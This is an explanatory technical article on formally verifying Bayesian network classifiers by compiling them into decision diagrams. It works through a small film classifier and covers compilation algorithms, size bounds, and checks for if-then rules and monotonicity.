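# Formal verification of Bayesian network classifiers and what it guarantees about their outputs

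## Bayesian network classifiers and what it means to verify one

A Bayesian network classifier assigns a case to a class by computing the probability of the class given the observed facts about the case. For example, it can compute the probability of a disease from a patient's test results, or the probability that a bank's applicant is creditworthy from their income and payment history. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a system meets a specification on every input it could receive. Engineers developed it for conventional software, but it also suits these classifiers because their inputs are usually discrete. A test is positive or negative, for instance, and an income is low, medium or high. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and a computer can in principle settle a claim about all of them by checking each one. In practice, there are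 often far too many to check individually, and proving that a classifier's outputs meet a specification does not necessarily prove that they are correct.

### The network, the posterior and the threshold

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Every node is a random variable, and every arrow runs from a parent to a variable that depends on it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. As Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025), in *BayesL*, define it, the meaning of the network is the joint distribution that results from multiplying the table entries together:

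P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Any other probability about these variables is a sum of entries of the joint distribution or, if it is conditional, one such sum divided by another.

A Bayesian network classifier has a class variable C, with values 1 (yes) and 0 (no), and a set of feature variables whose values the user will observe. The class is usually at the top of the graph and the features at the bottom. Any remaining variables are hidden, which means they are unobserved, and they model how the features are related. An instance x assigns a value to every feature. The posterior P(C = 1 | x) is the probability the network gives to C = 1 given those values.

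Often nobody needs that number for its own sake. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a network for three pregnancy tests, where the practical question is whether the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.9. That cut-off is the threshold T, and the network and the threshold together define the decision function f:

f(x) = 1 if P(C = 1 | x) ≥ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise

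The decision function describes the classifier's yes-or-no behaviour completely, whatever the implementation, as Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, point out. Two networks with different tables, or even different graphs, can have the same one. (Some definitions, including the one in Zhang and Darwiche (2026), *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, require a posterior strictly above the threshold. The difference matters only for an instance that lands exactly on it.)

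### A film classifier, worked through

*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) uses a small classifier of films as its example, and Shih's master's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), prints the same tables. The classifier has four binary features (A, G, F and M), two hidden variables (N1 and N2) and a threshold of 0.5. This section refers to the features by letter because their meanings don't affect the arithmetic.

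| Variable | Parents | Probability that the variable is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | none | 0.5 |
| A | C | 0.6 if C=0; 0.7 if C=1 |
| N1 | C | 0.3 if C=0; 0.9 if C=1 |
| N2 | N1 | 0.3 if N1=0; 0.7 if N1=1 |
| G | N1 | 0.5 if N1=0; 0.6 if N1=1 |
| M | N2 | 0.2 if N2=0; 0.9 if N2=1 |
| F | N1, N2 | 0.1 if both are 0; 0.8 if only N2=1; 0.3 if only N1=1; 0.9 if both are 1 |

These are fifteen numbers. A bare list of the joint distribution over seven binary variables would need 127.

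Take a film with A = G = F = M = 1. Since nobody observes N1 and N2, the calculation has to sum over their values. It is easiest to begin with N2, treating the two values of N1 separately:

- N1 = 0: P(F=1, M=1 | N1=0) = 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.230
- N1 = 1: P(F=1, M=1 | N1=1) = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.585

Multiplying by the probability of G = 1 gives 0.5 × 0.230 = 0.115 for N1 = 0 and 0.6 × 0.585 = 0.351 for N1 = 1. Now sum over N1, and bring in A and the prior probability of the class:

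- C = 1: 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.115 + 0.9 × 0.351) = 0.1146
- C = 0: 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.115 + 0.3 × 0.351) = 0.0557

The posterior is the first number divided by the sum of the two, 0.1146 / (0.1146 + 0.0557), or about 0.673. This is above 0.5, so the classifier outputs yes. Repeating these steps for the other fifteen instances completes the table.

| A | G | F | M | Posterior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
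| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.317 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.472 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.525 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.376 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.524 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.569 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.341 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.419 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.581 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | no |
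| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.483 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.632 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.673 | yes |

All seven positive instances have F = 1, and the only negative instance with F = 1 has A, G and M all equal to 0. The decision function is therefore "F and (A or G or M)". F alone brings the posterior to 0.472, just below the threshold, and adding any one of the other features raises it above the threshold. Without F, the other three together reach only 0.483. This short rule is hard to see from the seven probability tables. It also depends on the threshold as well as the tables. At a threshold of 0.6, only three instances stay positive, and the function becomes "F and A and (G or M)".

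The simplest Bayesian network classifier is naive Bayes, in which the class is the sole parent of every feature and there are no other variables. The features are then independent of one another given the class. The film network is not naive Bayes, because features F and M both depend on the hidden variable N2. As a result, among films with C = 1, its tables make F and M both 1 with probability 0.55, whereas independence would give 0.45.

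Independence makes the posterior much easier to compute. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and in naive Bayes each feature multiplies the odds of the class by a fixed factor. Chan and Darwiche take logarithms, so that the factors become weights to add up:

log odds(C=1 | x) = log odds(C=1) + w₁ + … + wₙ, where wᵢ = log [P(xᵢ | C=1) / P(xᵢ | C=0)]

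An admissions classifier from the 2018 paper by Shih and colleagues shows the effect. The prior probability of admission is 0.30, which makes the odds 0.43. For an applicant who has work experience and a good grade average, has applied before, and failed the entrance exam, the work experience multiplies the odds by 9.6, the grades by 8.8, the repeat application by 0.375, and the failed exam by 0.71. The resulting odds are about 9.6, which is a posterior probability of 0.906, so the classifier admits the applicant at any threshold up to that value.

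### Proof, counterexample and test

Verifying a classifier requires a model, here the network with its threshold, and a property, which is a precise statement about every instance. The result is either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an instance on which it fails. For the film classifier, the property "no film with F = 0 gets a yes" holds, and checking the eight rows with F = 0 proves it. The property "every film with A = 1 and G = 1 gets a yes" is false, and the instance with A = G = M = 1 and F = 0 is a counterexample. A counterexample is often more useful than a proof because a domain expert can judge from it whether the classifier or the property needs correcting.

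*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) follows the tradition of model checking, which explores every possibility automatically and gives sound and complete results. A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it finds a proof of every true one. Safety depends on soundness, but a sound method can still be of little use if it fails to prove most true properties. Much work on neural networks gives up some completeness for speed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how incomplete verifiers replace the exact question with a bound that is easier to compute, and how a loose bound makes them reject inputs on which the network is robust. When there are finitely many instances and the arithmetic is exact, this trade-off is unnecessary in principle, because checking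 every instance is both sound and complete.

Testing differs from verification in that it runs the classifier on only some cases, drawn at random or taken from past records, and looks for failures. Any failure is a counterexample, but a run without failures doesn't prove that the property holds, and it offers little reassurance if failures are rare. For example, a classifier with 22 binary features has 4,194,304 instances. If it violates a property on exactly one of them, 10,000 different instances chosen at random will include that one with a probability of about 0.24%. Past records may be even less likely to include it, because they cluster around common cases and may not contain that combination of feature values.

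Checking every instance would remove the gap, but n binary features give 2ⁿ instances, so each added feature doubles the work. At a million instances a second, the check takes about four seconds for 22 features, eighteen minutes for 30 and 36 years for 50. Features with more than two values increase the number of instances further. Chan and Darwiche built a naive Bayes classifier from a standard mushroom data set with 22 features, several of them many-valued. It has about 10¹⁴ instances, which would take about three years to check at the same speed. A million a second is also optimistic for a network with hidden variables, where every instance requires a longer sum of the kind shown above.

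The way around this is to reason about whole groups of instances at once, and most work in the field has sought better ways to do so. In 2003, Chan and Darwiche, at the University of California, Los Angeles, began translating naive Bayes classifiers into decision diagrams, graphs that reach the same decisions by testing one feature after another. The diagram for the mushroom classifier had 43,638 nodes. Shih, Choi and Darwiche extended the translation in 2018 to tree-shaped networks with hidden variables. Their *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, from the same year, used the diagrams for verification, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment, and their 2019 paper covered networks of any structure. In 2024, Stepka and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, turned the diagrams into logical formulas for general-purpose solvers. Nicoletti and colleagues designed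 a language for stating properties of a network's probabilities. The newest translation method, by Zhang and Darwiche, handles more than two classes and solved 492 of 554 benchmark problems within four hours each, compared with 166 for the 2019 method. A separate line of work, on networks whose probabilities are themselves uncertain, goes back at least to Zaffalon's naive credal classifier of 2002. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) builds on that classifier.

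### Decisions, posteriors and errors

"Verified" can refer to quite different claims about a classifier, and confusing them can lead readers to expect too much of a proof. Most of the work since 2003 concerns the decision function, f. For example, "No film with F = 0 gets a yes" is a claim about f alone. It would remain true if every posterior changed, as long as none of the eight posteriors for F = 0 reached 0.5.

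Claims about the posterior are more detailed than claims about the decision. The film classifier answers yes at both 0.524 and 0.673, so a proof about its decisions doesn't distinguish the two cases. Someone who acts on the stated probability, for instance by sending every case between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human, needs statements such as "the posterior never exceeds 0.68", which can also be proved from the table. Nicoletti and colleagues can check whether a particular conditional probability, such as that of a strong recommendation letter given a high grade, is at least 0.8. Their property fixes the evidence in advance, so it is weaker than a bound on the posterior for every instance, which must hold for all possible evidence.

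The decision function and the posterior depend on the threshold and on P, the distribution that the network defines, so a computer can prove things about them from the tables alone. The probability of error, P*(f(X) ≠ C), depends on P*, the actual frequencies in the world, which the tables may not match. If the film network's tables were exactly right, the classifier would still misclassify 38% of films, and no other rule using the same four features could do better. If the tables are wrong, the error rate could be higher or lower, but the proof that the decision function is "F and (A or G or M)" would still hold. Calibration, which is whether the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, also depends on P*.

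Stepka and colleagues found the same separation in real networks. They trained ten networks on 70% of 10,000 credit records, measured accuracy on the rest, and checked each network against eleven expert rules, such as a list of conditions under which an applicant must be rated creditworthy. The most compliant network provably satisfied seven of the rules and classified 72.30% of the test cases correctly, while another satisfied none and classified 72.40% correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks, explaining that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a robustness certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong on all nearby inputs.

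## Turning the classifier into a decision diagram

The table of sixteen instances for the film classifier is easy to check, but such a table doubles in length with each added binary feature. An ordered decision diagram represents the same decision function and often stays small. It is a directed graph with one starting node. Each inner node tests a feature and has one outgoing edge for each of that feature's values. All paths test the features in the same order, though a path may skip some, and every path ends at one of two nodes, yes or no. To classify an instance, we begin at the starting node and follow the edges that match the instance's values. Where two parts of the graph would be identical, the diagram keeps one copy and several paths lead to it. Diagrams with only binary features are called ordered binary decision diagrams, or OBDDs, which Randal Bryant introduced in 1986 for work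 with Boolean functions.

With the features in the order A, G, F, M, the film classifier's diagram has five inner nodes:

- The starting node tests A. If A = 1, the path goes to the first F node, and if A = 0, to the G node.
- The G node also leads to the first F node if G = 1. If G = 0, it leads to the second F node.
- The first F node ends in yes if F = 1 and in no if F = 0.
- The second F node ends in no if F = 0. If F = 1, it leads to the M node.
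- The M node ends in yes if M = 1 and in no if M = 0.

A decision tree that tested all four features on every path would need fifteen inner nodes. The size of a decision diagram also depends on the order in which it tests the features. Four nodes are enough if it tests F first, followed by A, G and M, because F = 0 determines the answer without further tests.

A useful compiler has to recognise when two partial instances (values for the first few features) lead to the same subgraph, before it builds that subgraph a second time. Listing all the instances first and looking for identical parts afterwards would gain little. The compilers of 2003 and 2019 both detect shared subgraphs by comparing a single number with an interval.

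### Naive Bayes and the running odds

Shih writes the naive Bayes test without logarithms, as a product:

prior odds × r₁ × … × rₙ ≥ T / (1 − T), where rᵢ is the likelihood ratio of feature i, the factor by which its value multiplies the odds

After reading the first k features, an algorithm needs to store only the product so far, called the running odds. Two partial instances with equal running odds therefore get the same decision for every setting of the remaining features. Chan and Darwiche based their algorithm on a stronger fact, that two partial instances with different running odds also get the same decisions if no setting of the remaining features brings one to the threshold and leaves the other below it.

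As an example, take three binary features, prior odds of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, so that the answer is yes when the final odds are at least 1. The likelihood ratio of the first feature is 4 if it is present and 1/4 if it is absent. For the second the ratios are 3 and 1/3, and for the third they are 4 and 1/4 again. After two features there are four possibilities:

| X₁ | X₂ | Running odds | Final odds if X₃ = 1 | Final odds if X₃ = 0 |
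|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 48, yes | 3, yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 16/3, yes | 1/3, no |
| 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 3, yes | 3/16, no |
| 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3, no | 1/48, no |

The running odds after (1,0) and after (0,1) differ, but in both cases the decision is the value of X₃. The same is true for any running odds in the range [1/4, 4), which is the equivalence interval of the node that tests X₃. Outside this range, X₃ can't change the decision, because odds below 1/4 are still less than 1 when multiplied by 4, and odds of 4 or more are still at least 1 when divided by 4. Both 4/3 and 3/4 lie in the interval, so both branches can share the node, and the finished diagram computes a majority vote of the three features.

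The algorithm works depth first. It begins with the prior odds, tries each value of the next feature and updates the odds. Then it searches the nodes it has already built at that depth for one whose interval contains the new odds. If it finds one, it draws an edge to it, and otherwise it builds a new node and continues from there. (An error in rounding near the end of an interval can therefore send a path to the wrong node.)

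The algorithm computes the intervals from the bottom of the diagram up. The yes end has the interval from T / (1 − T) to infinity, and the no end has everything below. For any other node, it divides each child's interval by the likelihood ratio on the edge to that child and keeps the overlap of the results. At the node after X₁ = 1, for instance, the child for X₂ = 1 has the interval [4, ∞), which becomes [4/3, ∞) after division by 3. The child for X₂ = 0 has [1/4, 4), which becomes [3/4, 12) after division by 1/3. The overlap is [4/3, 12), which contains the running odds at that node, 4.

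The same rule gives the interval [1/3, 3) for the starting node, so any prior probability from 0.25 to just under 0.75 would produce the same majority vote. In their network for pregnancy tests, which has a prior of 0.87 and a threshold of 0.9, Chan and Darwiche found that the prior could lie anywhere from 0.684 to just under 0.970 without changing any decision. They found that the other tables could vary in a similar way. For example, reducing the urine test's false negative rate from 27% to 10% and its false positive rate from 10.7% to 5% would leave every decision unchanged.

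### How large the diagram can become

Two counts limit the number of nodes at depth k, where the algorithm has read k of n binary features. There are only 2ᵏ partial instances of that length, so there can't be more than 2ᵏ nodes. There are also only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ways to complete a partial instance. Each completion multiplies the running odds by a fixed number, so it has one breakpoint, the value of the running odds at which its decision changes from no to yes. These breakpoints cut the line of possible odds into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 pieces, and all running odds within a piece can share a node. Adding up the depths gives the bound:

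number of nodes ≤ sum over k = 0, …, n of min(2ᵏ, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1)

The first count grows with depth while the second shrinks, and they meet halfway down at about 2^(n/2). The whole diagram therefore has on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, and building it takes on the order of n·2^(n/2) time. If features have up to b values, b replaces 2 in these bounds. For 50 binary features, the bound is about 100 million nodes, compared with about 10¹⁵ instances, and Chan and Darwiche considered classifiers of that size practical.

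Real diagrams are usually smaller than the bound. The two authors trained naive Bayes classifiers on standard data sets and, for each, kept the smallest diagram from about a hundred feature orders:

| Data set | Features | Instances | Bound on nodes | Smallest diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe positions | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Heart scans | 22 | 4 × 10⁶ | 6,153 | 609 |
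| Hepatitis patients | 19 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 1 × 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |

Even the diagram for chess endgames, with about 60,000 nodes, took less than five seconds to build. Much of the saving relative to the upper bound on diagram size comes from zeros and ones in the probability tables, which settle many cases early. The saving was largest for the mushroom classifier, which had a bound of about 10⁸ nodes and a diagram less than a thousandth of that size. Randomly generated classifiers have no such zeros, and their diagrams came closer to the bound. With 30 features, the bound was 98,317 nodes, and the diagrams averaged 66,160 nodes for random feature orders. Sorting the features by how strongly they move the odds reduced the average to about 50,100, with almost no difference between ascending and descending order. On the real data sets, the worst order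 for a naive Bayes classifier gave a diagram at most about twice the size of the best one.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid exponential growth in every case. Shih and colleagues showed in 2018 that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was always fast would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof uses number partitioning, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The classifier has one feature for each number a, which adds a to the log odds if it is present and subtracts a if it is absent. With a prior of 0.5, the final log odds of an instance are the sum of the numbers whose features are present minus the sum of the rest, so they are zero exactly when the two sums are equal.

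The number of instances with log odds above zero shows whether the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the total, so exactly half of the instances are positive if no total is zero, and fewer than half are positive otherwise. For 1, 2 and 4, which can't be split equally, four of the eight totals are positive. For 1, 2 and 3, where 1 + 2 = 3, two of the totals are zero and only three are positive. Counting the positive instances of a decision diagram takes time proportional to its size, so a compiler that always worked in polynomial time would also solve number partitioning in polynomial time.

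Some classifiers have no small diagram, which NP-hardness alone doesn't establish. Chubarian and Turán point out in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* that naive Bayes classifiers are linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum with a cut-off. Takenaga and colleagues had already proved that some linear threshold functions need diagrams of nearly exponential size, whatever the order of the features. The difficult cases need weights of very different sizes or high precision. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, the running sum can take at most 2W + 1 values, so the diagram needs at most that many nodes at any depth.

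One way to keep the diagram small is to treat nearly equal sums as equal, although this makes some decisions wrong. Chubarian and Turán did so for tree-augmented naive Bayes, in which a feature may have one other feature as a parent besides the class. For these classifiers, the diagram has to keep track of both the running sum and the values of any features whose children have not yet been read. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025) describes the extension to networks of bounded tree-width, a measure of how densely the variables are connected. The size of the approximate diagram is polynomial in the number of features, the precision of the probability tables and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

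The error, however, is an average over the network's own distribution of inputs. The diagram may disagree with the classifier on instances to which the network assigns low probability, and a property proved for every path through the diagram may not hold for the classifier on those instances. An approximate diagram may be acceptable as a readable summary of the classifier, but it gives up the main benefit of compilation for verification, which is that properties proved for the diagram also hold for the classifier. The verification work discussed below uses exact methods.

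### Networks with hidden variables

Running odds are not enough for most networks. In the film network, F and M both depend on the hidden variable N2, so the effect of M on the odds depends on the value of F. Shih and colleagues first solved this for tree-shaped networks, with a bound on the order of b^(3n/4) nodes for n features with b values each. A year later, they published a method for any network in which the class has no parents and the features have no children.

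The general method looks for a hidden variable H that splits the features into a group U, which the algorithm has read, and a group V, which it hasn't. H does this if V is independent of both U and the class once H is known. In the film network, N1 splits {A, G} from {F, M}, because A, G and the class provide information about F and M only through N1.

After reading the values u of the features in U, the algorithm constructs a subclassifier, a smaller network that covers only the remaining features. It disconnects H from its parents, makes it a child of the class, and removes the nodes that are no longer needed. The new prior of the class is P(C | u), and the new table for H is P(H | C, u). For A = G = 1, the prior of the class rises from 0.5 to 0.565. The probability of N1 = 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.340 for C = 0 and from 0.9 to 0.915 for C = 1. The tables for N2, F and M do not change. This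 subclassifier always makes the same decision from F and M as the full classifier makes from all four features.

The four combinations of A and G produce four subclassifiers, which are identical below N1 and differ only in those three numbers. To see when two of them make the same decisions, define for each value h of N1:

a_h = P(C=1, N1=h | u) − T × P(N1=h | u)

Some algebra turns the threshold test for a completion v, here a pair of values for F and M, into

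a₁ × P(v | N1=1) + a₀ × P(v | N1=0) ≥ 0

In this network N1 = 1 is evidence for the class, so a₁ is positive and a₀ negative for all four combinations. The answer is then yes when P(v | N1=0) / P(v | N1=1) is at most a₁ / (−a₀). The ratio on the left depends only on the features still to come, and the one on the right, which Shih calls the coefficient, only on those already read. The left-hand ratio is 0.39 for F = M = 1, 0.59 for F = 1 and M = 0, 1.71 for F = 0 and M = 1, and 2.91 for F = M = 0. The coefficients are:

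| A | G | Coefficient | Completions that get a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.54 | both with F = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.03 | both with F = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | both with F = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | only F = M = 1 |

Three of the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.71, so their subclassifiers have the same decision function, which the algorithm compiles once as the first F node in the diagram above. The remaining coefficient lies between 0.39 and 0.59 and leads to the second F node. As in naive Bayes, each interval runs from the last completion classified as yes to the first classified as no, and the algorithm searches the stored intervals to check whether it has already compiled an equivalent subclassifier. It stores intervals separately depending on whether H = 1 is evidence for or against the class, since the inequality points in opposite directions in the two cases.

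The algorithm needs such a variable repeatedly as it goes through the features, so it starts by looking for a block ordering, a division of the features into consecutive blocks with a binary splitting variable at every boundary. Within a block, it goes through all combinations of values. The order A, G, F, M allows blocks of a single feature, with N1 at the first two boundaries and N2 at the last. An order that makes the diagram small can make it slow to build. The order F, A, G, M led to the smaller diagram of four nodes, but no single variable separates both F from M and A from the class, so F, A and G have to form one block and the algorithm has to go through all eight of their combinations.

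The bounds follow from the same kind of counting as before. Suppose a block has p binary features, with a features before it and b features from its start to the end of the order. At most min(2ᵃ, 2ᵇ + 1) different subclassifiers can reach the block. Each expands into a tree over the block's p features, so the block contributes about 2^(p + min(a, b)) nodes. If w is the largest of these exponents over all blocks, the diagram has on the order of 2ʷ nodes. Building it takes time on the order of S × t + w × 2ʷ, where S is the number of value combinations within each block, summed over the blocks, and t is the time for one probability calculation in the network.

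How good these bounds are depends on the network's shape. For a chain of hidden variables with two features attached to each, w is about n/2, as in naive Bayes. If no hidden variable splits the features, they all form one block and S alone is 2ⁿ, so the method is no faster than checking every instance.

### Why time runs out first

Shih and colleagues tested their compiler on Andes, a 223-node network from a physics tutoring system. They used all 24 of the network's leaf variables as features and tried four different class variables. The resulting diagrams had 47 to 5,454 nodes and took 3.3 to 7.6 hours to compile. Another network, tcc4e, has only 98 nodes but more possible features. Using a sample of 38 of them, the compiler took 25.4 hours to produce a diagram with 22,508 nodes.

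All of these diagrams are tiny by the usual standards. An ordinary computer can store millions of nodes, and most checks on a finished diagram take time proportional to its size. Compiling the diagram is the slow part. The number of nodes depends on how many different subclassifiers there are, but the running time also depends on how many partial instances the algorithm has to examine before it finds them equivalent. Within a block of p features it examines all 2ᵖ, even if they all lead to the same node. Examining them requires probability calculations in the whole network, and the time these take grows exponentially with the network's width, which is about 18 for Andes. This is why compiling the 47-node diagram took over three hours, even though the function it represents is very simple.

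The diagram is usually smaller when the threshold is far above or below most of the posteriors, because nearly all instances then get the same answer and few partial instances need their own node. The majority vote in the earlier example has four inner nodes at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, only the instance with all three features present still gets a yes, and three nodes are enough. At 0.99, no instance does, and the diagram shrinks to a single end node. The threshold has a weaker effect on time. A threshold far from most of the posteriors leaves fewer different subclassifiers to expand, which reduces the second term of the time bound, w × 2ʷ. The first term stays the same because the number of combinations within the blocks and the time each probability calculation takes don't depend on the threshold.

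Benchmarks at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can therefore mix hard problems with nearly trivial ones. Zhang and Darwiche ran every problem in their benchmark twice, once at 0.5 and once at the average posterior over all instances, which usually brings the numbers of positive and negative instances closer together. A diagram is also compiled for a particular threshold, so changing the threshold can require rebuilding the diagram. For naive Bayes, the equivalence interval of the starting node gives the range of thresholds for which the diagram remains correct. The majority vote, for example, is correct for any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.75.

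Stepka and colleagues built their diagrams with the compiler by Shih and colleagues, citing its guarantees on time and size and its open-source code. Their features have several values each, so the nodes have more than two outgoing edges. They also hoped the method would extend to classifiers with more than two classes, but that needed a different approach.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the classifier usually picks the class with the highest posterior, and a single number is no longer enough to summarize a partial instance. Naive Bayes with three classes has two running odds, one for the first class against the third and one for the second against the third, so a partial instance corresponds to a point in a plane. For every completion, lines in the plane mark where the winning class changes, and two partial instances are equivalent if no such line separates their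 points. Chan and Darwiche noted in 2003 that the interval would have to become an equivalence region with one dimension fewer than the number of classes.

Regions of a plane have no natural order, so they are harder to search than intervals, which can be kept sorted. There can also be many more of them, because N points cut a line into N + 1 pieces, while N lines can cut a plane into a number of pieces that grows with N². For three classes, the counting argument above gives a bound on the order of 2^(2n/3) nodes instead of 2^(n/2). For m classes the exponent is n(m − 1)/m, which approaches the brute-force exponent n as m grows. The same problems arise with only two classes if a splitting variable H has three or more values. Each value of H contributes its own number a_h, and more than one ratio between these numbers matters, which is why the 2019 method requires binary splitting variables.

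The compiler that Zhang and Darwiche published in 2026 does without intervals. It compiles one logical formula per class, which is true of exactly the instances in that class. To do so, it arranges the network's variables in a tree of overlapping clusters, a standard device for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks. The variables that two neighbouring clusters share, their separator, play the part of the splitting variable H, but there may be several of them and they may have any number of values. After reading the values u of the features on the class's side of a separator, the algorithm compares class i with each other class j, and for each combination s of the separator's values it computes

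Δ_s = P(class i, u, s) − P(class j, u, s)

For any completion v, the final difference between the two classes is the sum of the Δ_s, each multiplied by P(v | s), which is never negative. If none of the Δ_s is above zero for some class j, class i can't win. If all of them are above zero for every j, class i is certain to win. In either case the algorithm doesn't need to look at the remaining features. If the signs are mixed, it looks at the next feature.

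In the film network, the check uses N2, which separates M from the other features. After A = G = F = 0, the difference between C = 1 and C = 0 is −0.0017 for N2 = 1 and −0.0331 for N2 = 0. Both are negative, so the answer is no and M is irrelevant. After A = G = 1 and F = 0, the differences are +0.0042 and −0.0268. Because the signs are mixed, the algorithm has to try both values of M, even though the answer is no for both. The check can therefore fail to detect that a feature is irrelevant, but it never skips a feature that could change the answer.

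The gain was large on the four Andes problems from 2019. The older times below are those Shih and colleagues published, so newer hardware may explain some of the difference.

| Class variable | Nodes, 2019 | Time, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 | Time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 47 | 3.3 hours | 5 | 12 seconds |
| CNBG | 2,893 | 6.8 hours | 2,453 | 30 seconds |
| VKE | 2,107 | 7.6 hours | 1,725 | 4 minutes |
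| MDA | 5,454 | 7.4 hours | 2,894 | 32 minutes |

On the same type of processor, the new compiler solved about three times as many of the 554 problems as the old one, even though it is written in Python, which is usually slower than the Java used for the old one. Zhang and Darwiche also compared the theoretical amount of work their method requires with that of checking every instance separately. Both amounts are exponential, but their method lowers the exponent for Andes from 40 to an average of 27.7, which reduces the work by a factor of about 5,000. (They count 22 leaf variables in Andes, not 24.) For win95pts, a network for diagnosing printer faults, the exponent falls from 25 to 17.1.

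The method from 2003 is still faster for naive Bayes. The new method's check can apply only at a separator that doesn't include the class. In naive Bayes, the class is the only link between the features, so every separator consists of the class itself and the check never applies. The new algorithm then has to go through all 2ⁿ instances, whereas the 2003 method needs time on the order of n·2^(n/2).

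The compiler also differs in its output, which is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, with negation only at the inputs, in which the branches of an "or" gate never share a feature. This form works well for explaining individual decisions. In a small example with three disease types, the circuit shows that high blood pressure and a positive CT scan are enough for a diagnosis of type 2, whatever the patient's heart rate. Other questions are easier to answer with an ordered diagram. Checking whether two diagrams with the same feature order are equal takes time proportional to their combined size, and no equally fast exact method is known for these circuits.

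## Checking properties on the decision diagram

A path through a decision diagram represents every instance that has the feature values along that path. A program can therefore prove a property of all instances by examining the diagram's nodes. The checks below visit each node or each pair of nodes once, so most take time proportional to N or N², where N is the number of nodes. The examples use the film classifier, with the decision function "F and (A or G or M)", and its five-node diagram for the order A, G, F, M.

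### If-then rules

An if-then rule requires a particular answer whenever some features have given values, as in "if A = 1 and G = 1, the answer is yes". To check this rule, the program starts at the top of the diagram. At nodes that test A or G, it follows only the edge that matches the condition, and at all other nodes it follows both edges. The rule holds if the program never reaches the "no" end. The program needs to visit each node at most once, so the check takes time proportional to N.

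In the film diagram, A = 1 leads to the first F node, and from there F = 0 leads to "no". This path shows that the rule is false for films with A = G = 1 and F = 0, whatever the value of M. To check the rule "if F = 0, the answer is no", the program follows only the F = 0 edge at each of the two F nodes. Both edges lead to "no", so the rule holds.

A condition can also be a longer formula, such as "at least two of A, G and M are 1". The program then builds a second diagram for the condition, with the same feature order, and searches both diagrams in parallel for feature values that satisfy the condition but lead to the wrong answer. The number of node pairs it has to visit is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

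Diagrams also make it easy to count violations. With binary features, the share of instances classified as positive from a node is the average of the shares for its two children. In the film diagram, the share is 1/2 at the M node and the first F node, 1/4 at the second F node, 3/8 at the G node and 7/16 at the top, which matches the seven positive instances in the table. Shih did this kind of count for a small neural network that recognises digits. Of the 378 billion images within six pixel changes of a particular image of a zero, the network misclassified about 20 million, or 0.005%. A SAT solver, which searches for one counterexample at a time, can't generally produce such a figure.

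### Monotone decisions and irrelevant features

A decision is monotone if raising a feature from 0 to 1, while the others stay the same, never changes a yes to a no. In an educational test, for example, if one student passes, another who answered all the same questions correctly and some more should pass too. Checking whether a network's decisions are monotone is generally hard using the network itself, but Shih and colleagues point out that on a binary diagram it takes time proportional to N².

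At each node, the program compares the subgraph for the value 0 with the subgraph for the value 1. Every setting of the remaining features that gets a yes from the former must also get a yes from the latter. The program goes through the two subgraphs in parallel, and the check fails if it reaches yes in the former and no in the latter. Storing the result for each pair of nodes avoids repeated work, which explains the bound of N². At the top of the film diagram, A = 0 leads to a subgraph for "F and (G or M)", and A = 1 to one for "F". Any film that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the shorter one. The other four nodes pass as well, so the film classifier's decisions are monotone. (The posterior could still fall when a feature rises, as long as it didn't cross the threshold. Ruling that out takes a separate proof.)

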